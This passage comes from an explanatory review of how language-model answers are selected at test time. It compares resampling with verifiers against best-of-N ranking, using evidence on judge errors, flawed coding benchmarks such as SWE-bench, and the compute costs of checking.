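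Resampling gives a user some protection because they can relax the acceptance threshold. With the misleading version, accepting any pass keeps accuracy at 0.71, while accepting only a high pass lowers it to 0. Best-of-N has no such threshold, so the only remedy is a smaller N. Finding the right threshold or N requires labelled data.

The curve has to be concave for each problem. A curve pooled across a benchmark can look concave even when the curves for individual problems are not, because it also reflects how well scores separate easy problems from hard ones.

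### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with open Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. The judges reasoned step by step and then scored each answer from 0 to 10. In most tests, the researchers averaged five scores per answer, because a single score takes few values and produces many ties.

They first studied individual GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong. For each one they collected 1,000 answers, estimated the judge's ROC curve from them, and simulated both methods by drawing from the same answers. The formulas matched the simulations closely, with errors below one percentage point on one question. This confirms the mathematics but does not test forecasting, because the curves and the simulated results came from the same data.

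On one question, best-of-N accuracy was nearly identical for different judges with up to three candidates, but diverged with more. On another question, resampling beat best-of-N at the same number of samples with both judges tested, even though one judge's curve was not quite concave.

They then ran both methods on the whole of GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B judged them. Resampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a run without an accepted answer counted as wrong. On both sets, resampling was more accurate at small budgets, but best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, accuracy was the same with both judges at small budgets and clearly differed only as the budget grew.

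The theorems cover one problem at a time, so the results on whole benchmarks add useful evidence. These results come from small generators without Qwen3's reasoning mode, on mathematics questions with short answers. It is an open question how large the early advantage of resampling would be for a current reasoning model or a coding agent.

### How far selection moves the answers

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse what happens if there is a limit on how much selection can change the answers a user sees. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another with as little change as possible, measured here by the share of answers that have to be replaced. Turning a generator that is right 20% of the time into one that is always right means replacing at least 80% of its answers.

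Their measure of change is the one Huang and colleagues used for how well a generator covers good answers: the average, over returned answers, of how much more probable selection has made each one. For plain resampling it equals 1/s, where *s* is the share of samples that the check accepts. That is also the average number of samples, 3.6 in the example. Without a binding limit, plain resampling falls short of perfect accuracy by

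(1 − p) × (1 − (p/s) × J)

where J = t − f is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. With J = 0.9, the shortfall is 0.29, which is the gap between 0.71 and 1.

If the limit on change is 2 instead, plain resampling exceeds it. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a loop that also accepts some answers the check has rejected. In the example, with a limit of 2, the loop would take 2.6 samples on average and be right 52% of the time. A method that recognised correct answers perfectly would be right 60% of the time under the same limit.

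As the limit loosens, the gap between a real method and the best method allowed first grows, while the best method improves faster than the real one. The gap may then shrink if the check is good enough, and finally it levels off. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from their analysis and experiments that methods like rejection sampling suit tight limits and methods like best-of-N suit loose ones. This conclusion adds a condition to the comparison by Dorner and colleagues, who set no such limit.

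### Generative reward models

The "verifiers" of Cobbe and colleagues were rankers under the working distinction. But they were trained to predict the probability that an answer is correct, so a threshold on their scores has a natural meaning, unlike a threshold on the scores of a reward model trained on preferences.

Generative reward models come even closer to giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, the model first writes out a step-by-step check of the solution, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

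In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each before a 20% discount. One wrong solution used $8 as the monthly price of both. A conventional reward model scored it 0.999, while a generative one identified the mistake and scored it 0.0015. On a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, the conventional model's score was 0.827 and the generative model's was 0.438. A verifier with a threshold of 0.4 would have accepted that solution, but a ranker would not select it if any correct solution scored higher.

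Zhang and colleagues used these scores for best-of-N. When a 9-billion-parameter model ranked solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the reward model had been trained only on grade-school mathematics.

Stroebl and colleagues list Zhang and colleagues' method under imperfect verification and cite the study as evidence that ranking does worse than other methods. But Zhang and colleagues ranked answers with both conventional and generative reward models. Their comparison shows that one kind of score is better for ranking than another, not that accepting or rejecting answers beats ranking them.

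### Hybrid methods

Several other methods combine ranking, voting and checking, and their names don't always match what they do.

| Method | What decides the choice | By the working distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that scores from 0 to 10 | The highest score, or a threshold | Either, depending on use |
| Reward-weighted vote | The total score behind each final answer | Ranker |
| Filter before best-of-N | A check, then a score | Verifier followed by ranker |
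| CodeT | Agreement between sampled programs and generated tests | Closer to a ranker |
| Tree of Thoughts | Scores for partial solutions, and verdicts that some are hopeless | Both |
| Chain-of-Verification | Nothing, since it revises one answer | Neither |

A reward-weighted vote adds up the scores of all samples that end in the same answer. Suppose three samples end in 12 with a score of 0.2 each, two end in 15 with 0.5 each, and one ends in 9 with 0.8. A plain vote returns 12, best-of-N returns 9, and the weighted vote returns 15. With many samples, it returns the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. If the scores can only be 0 or 1, it counts votes among accepted answers, as Filter-Vote does.

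A filter before a ranker helps because it can remove wrong answers that the ranker would overrate. *T1* (2025) applies this to small language models by using software tools to reject wrong solutions. A theorem in the paper shows that rejecting more wrong answers always raises best-of-N accuracy in a simple case where half of all samples are correct and the score is a noisy 0 or 1. For example, with two candidates, a score that recognises 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones gives an accuracy of 65%. If it recognises 95% of wrong answers, accuracy rises to 69%.

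CodeT, a method from 2022, selects programs using tests that a language model wrote. These tests can be wrong, so CodeT looks for agreement between tests and programs. Stroebl and colleagues classify it as an imperfect verifier based on unit tests. However, they define a verifier as judging each candidate independently, and how CodeT ranks a program depends on the other samples. Like majority voting, CodeT can therefore fail when the model repeatedly misreads the task in the same way, because the wrong programs and wrong tests can agree.

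A false negative does more harm in Tree of Thoughts than in ordinary resampling, because abandoning a partial solution removes every solution that would have started from it. Chain-of-Verification checks individual facts without accepting or rejecting the whole answer, but a designer could use those checks to do so, for example by rejecting answers in which too many facts fail.

### What the word "verifier" can hide

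Many researchers use "verifier" for anything that helps choose an answer. *FUSE* (2026), which combines several imperfect scores without labelled data, uses it for the model whose scores pick the winner in best-of-N. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) treats reward models and verifiers as one category. This broad usage makes it easy to apply results about one method to the other, as the work on ROC curves does. But readers can't tell from the word whether a system can decline to answer, and they may think a top-ranked answer is guaranteed to be correct.

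Yoshiyama and colleagues define a verifier as a rule for selecting among candidate solutions, which lets them place very different checks on one scale of strength. The weakest verifier accepts every program. Three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the others use LiveCodeBench's public tests, its private tests, or both. The combined tests also determine which programs count as correct in the final results, so selecting with them gives perfect precision even if the tests miss bugs.

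The word "correct" is similarly ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the unit tests, and an answer graded by a language-model judge as correct if it scores above a threshold. This gives their theory the fixed standard of truth it needs, but it rules out by definition the kind of false positive that Stroebl and colleagues measured.

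## How reliable are the checks available in practice?

Treating a program as correct because it passes its tests makes sense only if the tests are good. Outside formal proof, the most common checks are tests and language models acting as judges. Researchers have measured how often each accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. These two rates and the generator's accuracy determine how accurate a resampling loop can get.

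### Tests that reject correct programs

Some test suites give different results on the same program. In 2024 Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had such inconsistent suites, which occasionally failed even the human fix. Two of these problems involve Python sets, whose items have no fixed order. The human fix sorts the items, but some model-written patches don't, so they pass on some runs and fail on others. Leaving out the affected problems hardly changed the coverage results.

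Inconsistent tests are a particular problem for resampling, because every new patch gets another chance to pass by luck. Requiring a patch to pass several runs lets fewer faulty patches through, but it also rejects more correct ones. If a faulty patch passes half the time, requiring three passes in a row cuts its chance of being accepted to one in eight. But if the same tests fail a correct patch one time in ten, the same rule rejects 27% of correct patches.

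Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one listed solution failed. The causes included tests that accept only one of several valid outputs and test inputs that break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive whole number. A program had generated these invalid inputs by altering existing ones. The share of correct solutions that the tests reject may be much lower than 35 in 122, since a single rejected solution is enough for a problem to be counted.

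SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of its 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken (27%), and a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken (34%). Some tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in only 4% of tasks by the agents' count and 9% by the engineers'. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

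Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a lower share of tasks in the older SWE-bench Verified, 5% to 10%, are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. But even a clear, solvable task can have tests that miss bugs. Yu and colleagues found tests that missed bugs in 251 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

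They then used a language model to write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One was meant to stop a geometry program from rejecting real coordinates as imaginary in one mode. It removed the check in that mode, so the program then accepted coordinates that were imaginary. The researchers estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong.

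Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary greatly with how thoroughly researchers test them. Yu and colleagues' tests rejected 20% of 11,041 passing patches, while UTBoost, an earlier set of model-written tests, rejected 105 of the same patches, or 1%. The new tests lowered agents' scores by 14.6 points on average, compared with 0.7 for UTBoost. Without the tests aimed at deliberately wrong fixes, the new set still lowered scores by 11.3 points, so those tests account for only about a quarter of the difference between the two sets.

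Studies also differ in which patches they count, whether they treat the human fix as the only standard, and how they handle unclear cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends reporting wrong patches caught together with correct patches kept, cases left unresolved, and the resources used for checking.

Project maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the AI patches against that figure instead of 100%. Even with this adjustment, about half of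 the AI patches would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but many had style or code quality problems. The precision of a test suite therefore depends on whether the user wants a patch that works or one that a maintainer would accept. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. False negatives were rarer. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

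Stronger tests catch more wrong patches, but they need to be checked too, because they can reject correct ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, and finds 484 wrong patches that pass the existing tests. The researchers turned demonstrations of these errors into new tests, and kept a test only if the human fix and every passing patch not known to be wrong also passed it. The new tests caught 264 of the 484. On 81 tasks the researchers could add no tests, usually because every passing patch apart from the human fix was wrong, which left no other correct patch to show that a new test would accept a different valid solution.

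### Tests that the model chooses or writes

A coding agent usually runs some tests before it submits a patch. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the moment in each of 893 runs by the open model Qwen3.6-27B when the agent first passed a test it had chosen to run.

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patches that also passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
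| Other tests from the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear | 22% | 70% |

Even after a pass on the most relevant file, 28% of patches failed the hidden tests. Stopping there rarely meant missing a correct patch, though. With one agent framework, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-chosen test did so with a patch that failed the hidden tests, but only 2% to 6% later reached one that passed. A better check would have identified these wrong patches, but the same run would rarely have fixed them. A fresh sample might have done better.

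Tests that a model writes from scratch can be wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that between 14% and 22% of the unit tests written by four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, expected incorrect behaviour. The paper calls such tests false positives, but in a resampling loop they cause false negatives, because a correct program fails them. If 17% of tests are wrong and their errors are independent, a correct program has a 39% chance of passing all of five tests and a 16% chance of passing all of ten.

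Choosing the program that passes the most tests avoids this problem, but it uses the verifier as a ranker. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes two ways this choice can fail. The tests may not separate correct programs from wrong ones, or the selection rule may not use the differences they reveal. CodeT, which looks for agreement between programs and tests, can help with the second failure, but no selection rule can fix the first.

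A model's tests may also overlook the same cases as its programs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests target the kinds of mistakes models make and miss many bugs in human-written code. This matters less when a model wrote all the candidates. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), wrong programs from two small models (at most 3 billion parameters) failed so many tests that any one test caught them about as well as another. However, Iyengar's results suggest that the errors of stronger generators are harder to catch.

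Misleading task descriptions can worsen both the programs and the tests that models write. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming problems and had models write both the candidate programs and the tests. Single-sample accuracy fell, and the models wrote far fewer tests that could expose a wrong program. The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected programs also widened, so more of the correct programs went unused.

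### When do judges make mistakes?

Zhou and colleagues measured the errors of 14 open models and GPT-4o as judges on 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each judge reasoned step by step and then called an answer correct or incorrect, without seeing the answer key.

Judges rejected a smaller share of correct answers (false negatives) as problems got easier, but their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend. Individual cases suggest that judges reject correct answers to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own answer is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard. This is bad for resampling, because correct answers to hard problems are already rare.

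The generator's strength mainly affected the rate of false positives, the wrong answers that a judge accepts. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds of correctness by 1/0.32, or 3.1, for the weaker generator and by only 1/0.83, or 1.2, for the stronger one. On a problem with a 0.2 chance of success per sample, the probability that an accepted answer is correct would be at most 0.44 for the weaker generator and 0.23 for the stronger one.

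Zhou and colleagues measured a judge's ability by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the judge's own skill at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 0.65. On hard questions in ordinary language, judges did worse than guessing.

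A stronger judge is therefore not always worth using. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by similarly small amounts, about 10 points at most, on very easy problems, very hard problems, and the answers of a strong generator. These judges are old, and most did not have a built-in reasoning mode. In further tests with reasoning models, difficulty affected the judging of correct answers in the same way, but longer reasoning improved the judging and changed the pattern for wrong answers.

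A judge's verdict can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) finds that models are more likely to overrate code by language models than code by people. Every judge in the study underrated the correctness of human-written code. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Such a bias would do the most harm in comparisons between a model's work and a person's. If one model wrote all the candidates, the bias favours none of them in particular, but it may still make the judge too lenient.

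### Asking the same judge again

A judge's verdict on the same answer can vary from one attempt to the next. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts reduces errors only if most verdicts on that answer are right. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of seven verdicts accepts it 71% of the time.

In *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026), three open reasoning models judged written solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92% to 98% of the correct solutions that followed the usual steps, but only 15% to 24% of the correct solutions that took a detour, such as doubling both sides first. They evidently relied more on whether a solution had a familiar form than on whether each step was valid.

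GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly on 76.3% of the solutions with detours when it gave a single verdict, and on 32.0% when it took a majority vote of seven verdicts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for the other two models. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting makes a wrong rule more stable.

The mechanism is real, but voting can't explain most of this fall. If a majority of seven independent verdicts is right only 32% of the time, the individual verdicts are right at most about 46% of the time on average, which is already 30 points below 76.3%. The single verdicts came from greedy decoding and the seven from sampling at a temperature of 0.3, so the change in decoding, or another difference in the set-up, probably caused most of the fall. Voting also helped in some cases after extra training. It raised the accuracy of one version of Qwen3-14B from 77.9% to 84.5% at judging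 whether every step of a solution with detours was valid.

A more successful use of repeated verdicts is to rank answers by how often the judge accepts them. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own work in this way:

1. Sample 200 solutions to a problem.
2. Ask the model 50 times whether each solution is correct. Each time, it first rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting proofs and then looks for errors.
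3. Score each solution by the share of verdicts that accept it, and return the highest-scoring one.
4. If the three top scores are within five percentage points and the answers differ, compare those solutions in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most comparisons.

On the larger benchmarks, a first round that used less compute removed weak solutions before the rest received the full set of verdicts. The table gives the number of problems solved.

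| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 problems | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 problems | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 problems | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

One AIME problem shows why scores work better here than yes-or-no votes. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. The judge accepted the correct solution in 98% of its verdicts and the best-scoring wrong answer in 76%. A majority vote over the verdicts would have accepted both, but ranking by acceptance rate picked the correct one.

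Without the pairwise comparisons, self-verification solved 457 MATH problems, three fewer than plain voting. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook errors but find them more easily when given a likely location, such as the point where two solutions diverge.

On problems with at least one correct sample, the judge picked a correct solution more often as the number of samples grew, even though it had more wrong solutions to reject. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and fully justified, which makes it easier to recognise.

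All these results come from single runs, and AIME has only 15 problems. The method also depends on careful prompting. Zhao and colleagues built a test from pairs of correct and wrong answers left over from their experiments, and gave other models only simple instructions. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong answers and o1-preview 69%. GPT-4o picked the correct answer from a pair 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These leftover answers are probably harder to judge than typical ones.

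### Scoring the candidates together

Comparing solutions in pairs takes many calls to a large model. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* describes a small network that processes all the candidates together. It estimates the probability that each candidate is correct, using the generator's internal representations of the final answers and the share of candidates that agree with each answer.

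Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate from 64 generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 58.7% of the problems in AMC12, a mathematics competition. The best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reached 55.2%. A version of the network that processed one candidate at a time did no better than a simpler scorer, so the improvement came from processing the candidates together.

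The network also lost little accuracy when the software was bad at recognising equivalent answers. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, replacing normal answer matching with random matching lowered the network's accuracy from 34.8% to 33.6%, while that of a weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. The gains became clear only with 16 or more candidates, and the tests covered only mathematics. The method needs access to the generator's internal representations, so it is mainly useful with open models.

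### Checking an answer piece by piece

Questions for search agents often combine several conditions, and a wrong answer may meet most of them. A single overall score can hide the one that fails. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, therefore split the question before checking any answers:

1. A model turns the question into a list of smaller questions, one for each condition.
2. For each candidate answer, it searches for evidence on every condition and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.
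3. The candidate's score is the share of conditions marked as supported.
4. If a candidate meets every condition, the loop stops and returns it. Otherwise, it returns the candidate with the highest score when the budget runs out.

The method works as a verifier when an answer meets every condition and as a ranker when no answer does. With GPT-5-mini as both generator and checker, accuracy on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 49.5% with one sample to 60.5% with four and 70.0% with 16. Accuracy with majority voting barely changed as the number of samples grew, because correct answers were often rare among many plausible wrong ones.

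With four samples per question, FineVerify had only a small advantage over simpler ways of ranking. It chose a correct answer for 121 of the 200 questions, compared with 119 (59.5%) for picking the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence. The reported selection rates imply that only 122 questions had a correct answer among the four samples, so almost all of FineVerify's failures occurred because the generator produced no correct answer. The advantage grew with larger pools, where simpler scores improved slowly or stopped improving.

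Accuracy with four samples dropped from 60.5% to 50.5% when the checker counted "not found" the same as "supported". The checker can also fail if the list of conditions is incomplete, because a wrong answer that fails only the missing condition can get a perfect score. The loop then stops on that answer, however many samples remain. The checks also revealed ten errors in the benchmark, including questions with more than one valid answer, which the researchers corrected before computing these results.

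### Combining weak judges

Several verifiers can make up for one another's mistakes, but a user has to know how much to trust each one. Weaver, a 2025 system that Zhou and colleagues cite, combines weak verifiers to approximate a strong one. It relies on weak supervision, which uses noisy signals in place of reliable labels.

Agreement between judges can be such a signal. Suppose each judge is right equally often on correct and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

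2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies without a single known answer. For example, if judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. (This assumes that they do better than chance.)

Even when these accuracies are known, the benefit may be small. A majority vote of the three is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than A alone. Three independent judges who were each right 80% of the time would gain more from voting, reaching 89.6%.

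The calculation also assumes that judges make independent errors, which is doubtful. Judges that make the same mistakes agree more often, so the calculation overestimates their accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that the problem is serious. Combining different kinds of checks, such as tests, a judge and a search for evidence, may work better than adding similar judges, because the errors of different checks have different causes.

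### Do better checks remove the ceiling?

The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues derived applies to a given check, so a better check moves it. For instance, when Zhao and colleagues told the judge to rewrite each solution before checking it, the share of correct AIME solutions it accepted rose from 89% to 93%, and the share of wrong ones fell from 12% to 7%. On a problem with a 0.2 chance of success per sample, these rates raise the ceiling from 0.65 to 0.77. On MATH problems the effect was smaller, and the same calculation gives 0.54 and 0.56. (Their table uses "false positive" for a rejected correct answer, the opposite of the meaning here.)

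Repeating a check can also raise the ceiling substantially, but only up to a limit set by the errors the check consistently misses. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers 80% of the time and most wrong answers 30% of the time, but 5% of wrong answers are persuasive enough to be accepted 90% of the time. For a generator with a 0.2 chance of success, the ceiling is 0.38 with one verdict per answer, 0.59 with a majority vote of seven, and 0.83 with unlimited verdicts. Raising it further requires new information, such as a better test, a retrieved document or another solution to compare.

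Better checks can also let a weaker model outperform a single attempt by a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Pro, one sample | Flash, vote of 200 | Flash, self-verification of 200 | Pro, self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 problems | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 426 | 440 | 445 | 467 |
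| LiveBench Math, 200 problems | 104 | 92 | 104 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 problems | 63 | 84 | 84 | 97 |

Flash with self-verification matched or beat a single attempt by Pro on all four problem sets. Voting did just as well on the reasoning problems, so not all of the gain came from checking. When Pro also checked 200 of its own solutions, it outperformed Flash on every set.

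## Which technique gets the most from the same compute?

In 2024 Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an answer from identical samples, so any difference in accuracy came from the selection method. They used a majority vote, best-of-N with an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. With 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, almost every problem had at least one correct sample. But going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised even the best method's accuracy by less than one percentage point, or about one more problem out of 128.

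Selection stops improving at about 100 samples according to the paper's main text, or several hundred according to its abstract. The gains are so small that the difference hardly matters to a user. The reward model's failure is more surprising than majority voting's, because a good ranker can find rare correct answers and ArmoRM had scored highly on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

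The three methods used the same number of samples but different amounts of compute, because scoring answers takes more compute than counting votes, which takes almost none.

### What selection costs

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads a whole solution therefore does about as much arithmetic as the 8-billion-parameter generator that wrote it. For the same arithmetic, a vote could have twice as many samples. If the generator has 70 billion parameters, the same reward model adds only about 11%. (Reading usually takes less time than writing, because the hardware can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.)

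A judge that writes out its reasoning uses far more compute. In the AIME experiments of Zhao and colleagues, self-verification took 10,000 checks per problem, while majority voting over the same solutions needed none.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both costs. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

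S × (1 + λV)

unchecked solutions. Their trained judges could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 checks, one solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

The judge needed about 16 times as much compute as majority voting to match its results. It used only a quarter as many solutions, but it checked each one 32 times.

### Voting against a judge that reasons

In these experiments, the same model wrote the solutions and judged them. The two smallest models first received extra training in judging. For that training, GPT-4o wrote example checks while seeing the reference solution, and the researchers kept the checks that reached the right verdict. The larger models judged from a prompt, without extra training.

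The researchers compared many combinations of solutions and checks with majority voting that used the same total compute. Voting was better at small budgets in every setting. The table shows how much compute the judge needed relative to voting at its best.

| Model | Test | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
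| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | Not reported | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so a user with more compute could use the rest to check solutions without giving up any gains from voting. The 3.8% gain from checking took about as much compute as generating 16,000 solutions.

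Most of the gains are small, given that the researchers used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. A 1.7% gain on MATH is about two problems. The same pattern appeared with every model, which is stronger evidence than any single gain.

The judge helped most on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, using it solved up to 30% more problems than voting. A trained judge reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with as little as a sixteenth of the compute. An even better judge could overtake voting at a smaller compute budget.

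Using a judge means dividing compute between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the total compute. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

### Adding a cheap score to the vote

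A conventional reward model uses less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning, because it scores a solution without generating text. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports that ranking by these scores alone did worse than majority voting. Combining the scores with the vote improved on plain voting by up to 5.1% on AIME 2025 and added only 2% to the compute. With equal computing time of up to 22.5 minutes, the combination also beat the reasoning judge.

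A weighted vote depends less on accurate scores than best-of-N does. One overrated solution can win best-of-N by itself, but in a weighted vote it has to outweigh all the solutions that agree on another answer. The scores still have to be informative, since the weighted vote in Brown and colleagues' tests levelled off along with the other two methods.

The extra compute can be higher than 2%. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) timed generation and scoring for generators with 2 to 9 billion parameters and answers of at most 512 tokens. Generating the answers took 6 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 30 minutes. Scoring should add a much smaller share of compute when a small model scores a large generator's answers.

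### Voting with reasoning models

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with other methods that need no trained reward model, including best-of-N with the model scoring its own answers, repeated revision of a draft, and mixture-of-agents, which combines several responses into one. For two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, majority voting beat almost every alternative on MATH, AIME and GPQA. For Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, the more elaborate methods occasionally did better than majority voting.

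The study supports voting over self-scoring and revision, but it doesn't show that voting beats a good trained reward model. The revision methods that used the most compute were run only once, so their results are noisy.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, was competitive with the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-70B only at very small budgets, and did not catch up even with 256 samples per question. When the researchers cut a reasoning model's thinking short and made it answer immediately, its accuracy fell towards that of the non-reasoning models. A user should therefore consider switching to a reasoning model before drawing hundreds of samples from a non-reasoning one, although each extra vote from a reasoning model takes more compute because its samples are longer.

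Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that a reasoning model's shorter answers to hard problems were more often correct. Picking the shortest answer takes no extra compute, but it isn't reliable. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports a test of this rule on problems whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. On the Countdown arithmetic puzzles, the sample with the shortest reasoning was correct 86.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. On GSM8K, majority voting did better, at 75.4% compared with 69.9%.

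### When correct answers are in the minority

The same October 2026 study separates problems where most of the 32 samples were correct from problems where fewer than half were. Its scorer is a second copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter generator, trained to judge how well the reasoning fits the answer.

| Problems | Number | Trained scorer | Majority vote | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
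| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

(The vote can still win some of the minority problems, since it doesn't need more than half the samples.)

On GSM8K, the scorer got about 27 problems right that the vote got wrong, and about 23 wrong that the vote got right, so the two methods looked equal overall. A scorer is most useful on problems where the generator is usually wrong, and it can do harm where the generator is usually right. A weighted vote is one way to limit that harm.

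The study also compares the methods when both can stop early. These figures include the number of samples but not the compute used to score them. Scoring roughly doubles the arithmetic per sample because the scorer is as large as the generator.

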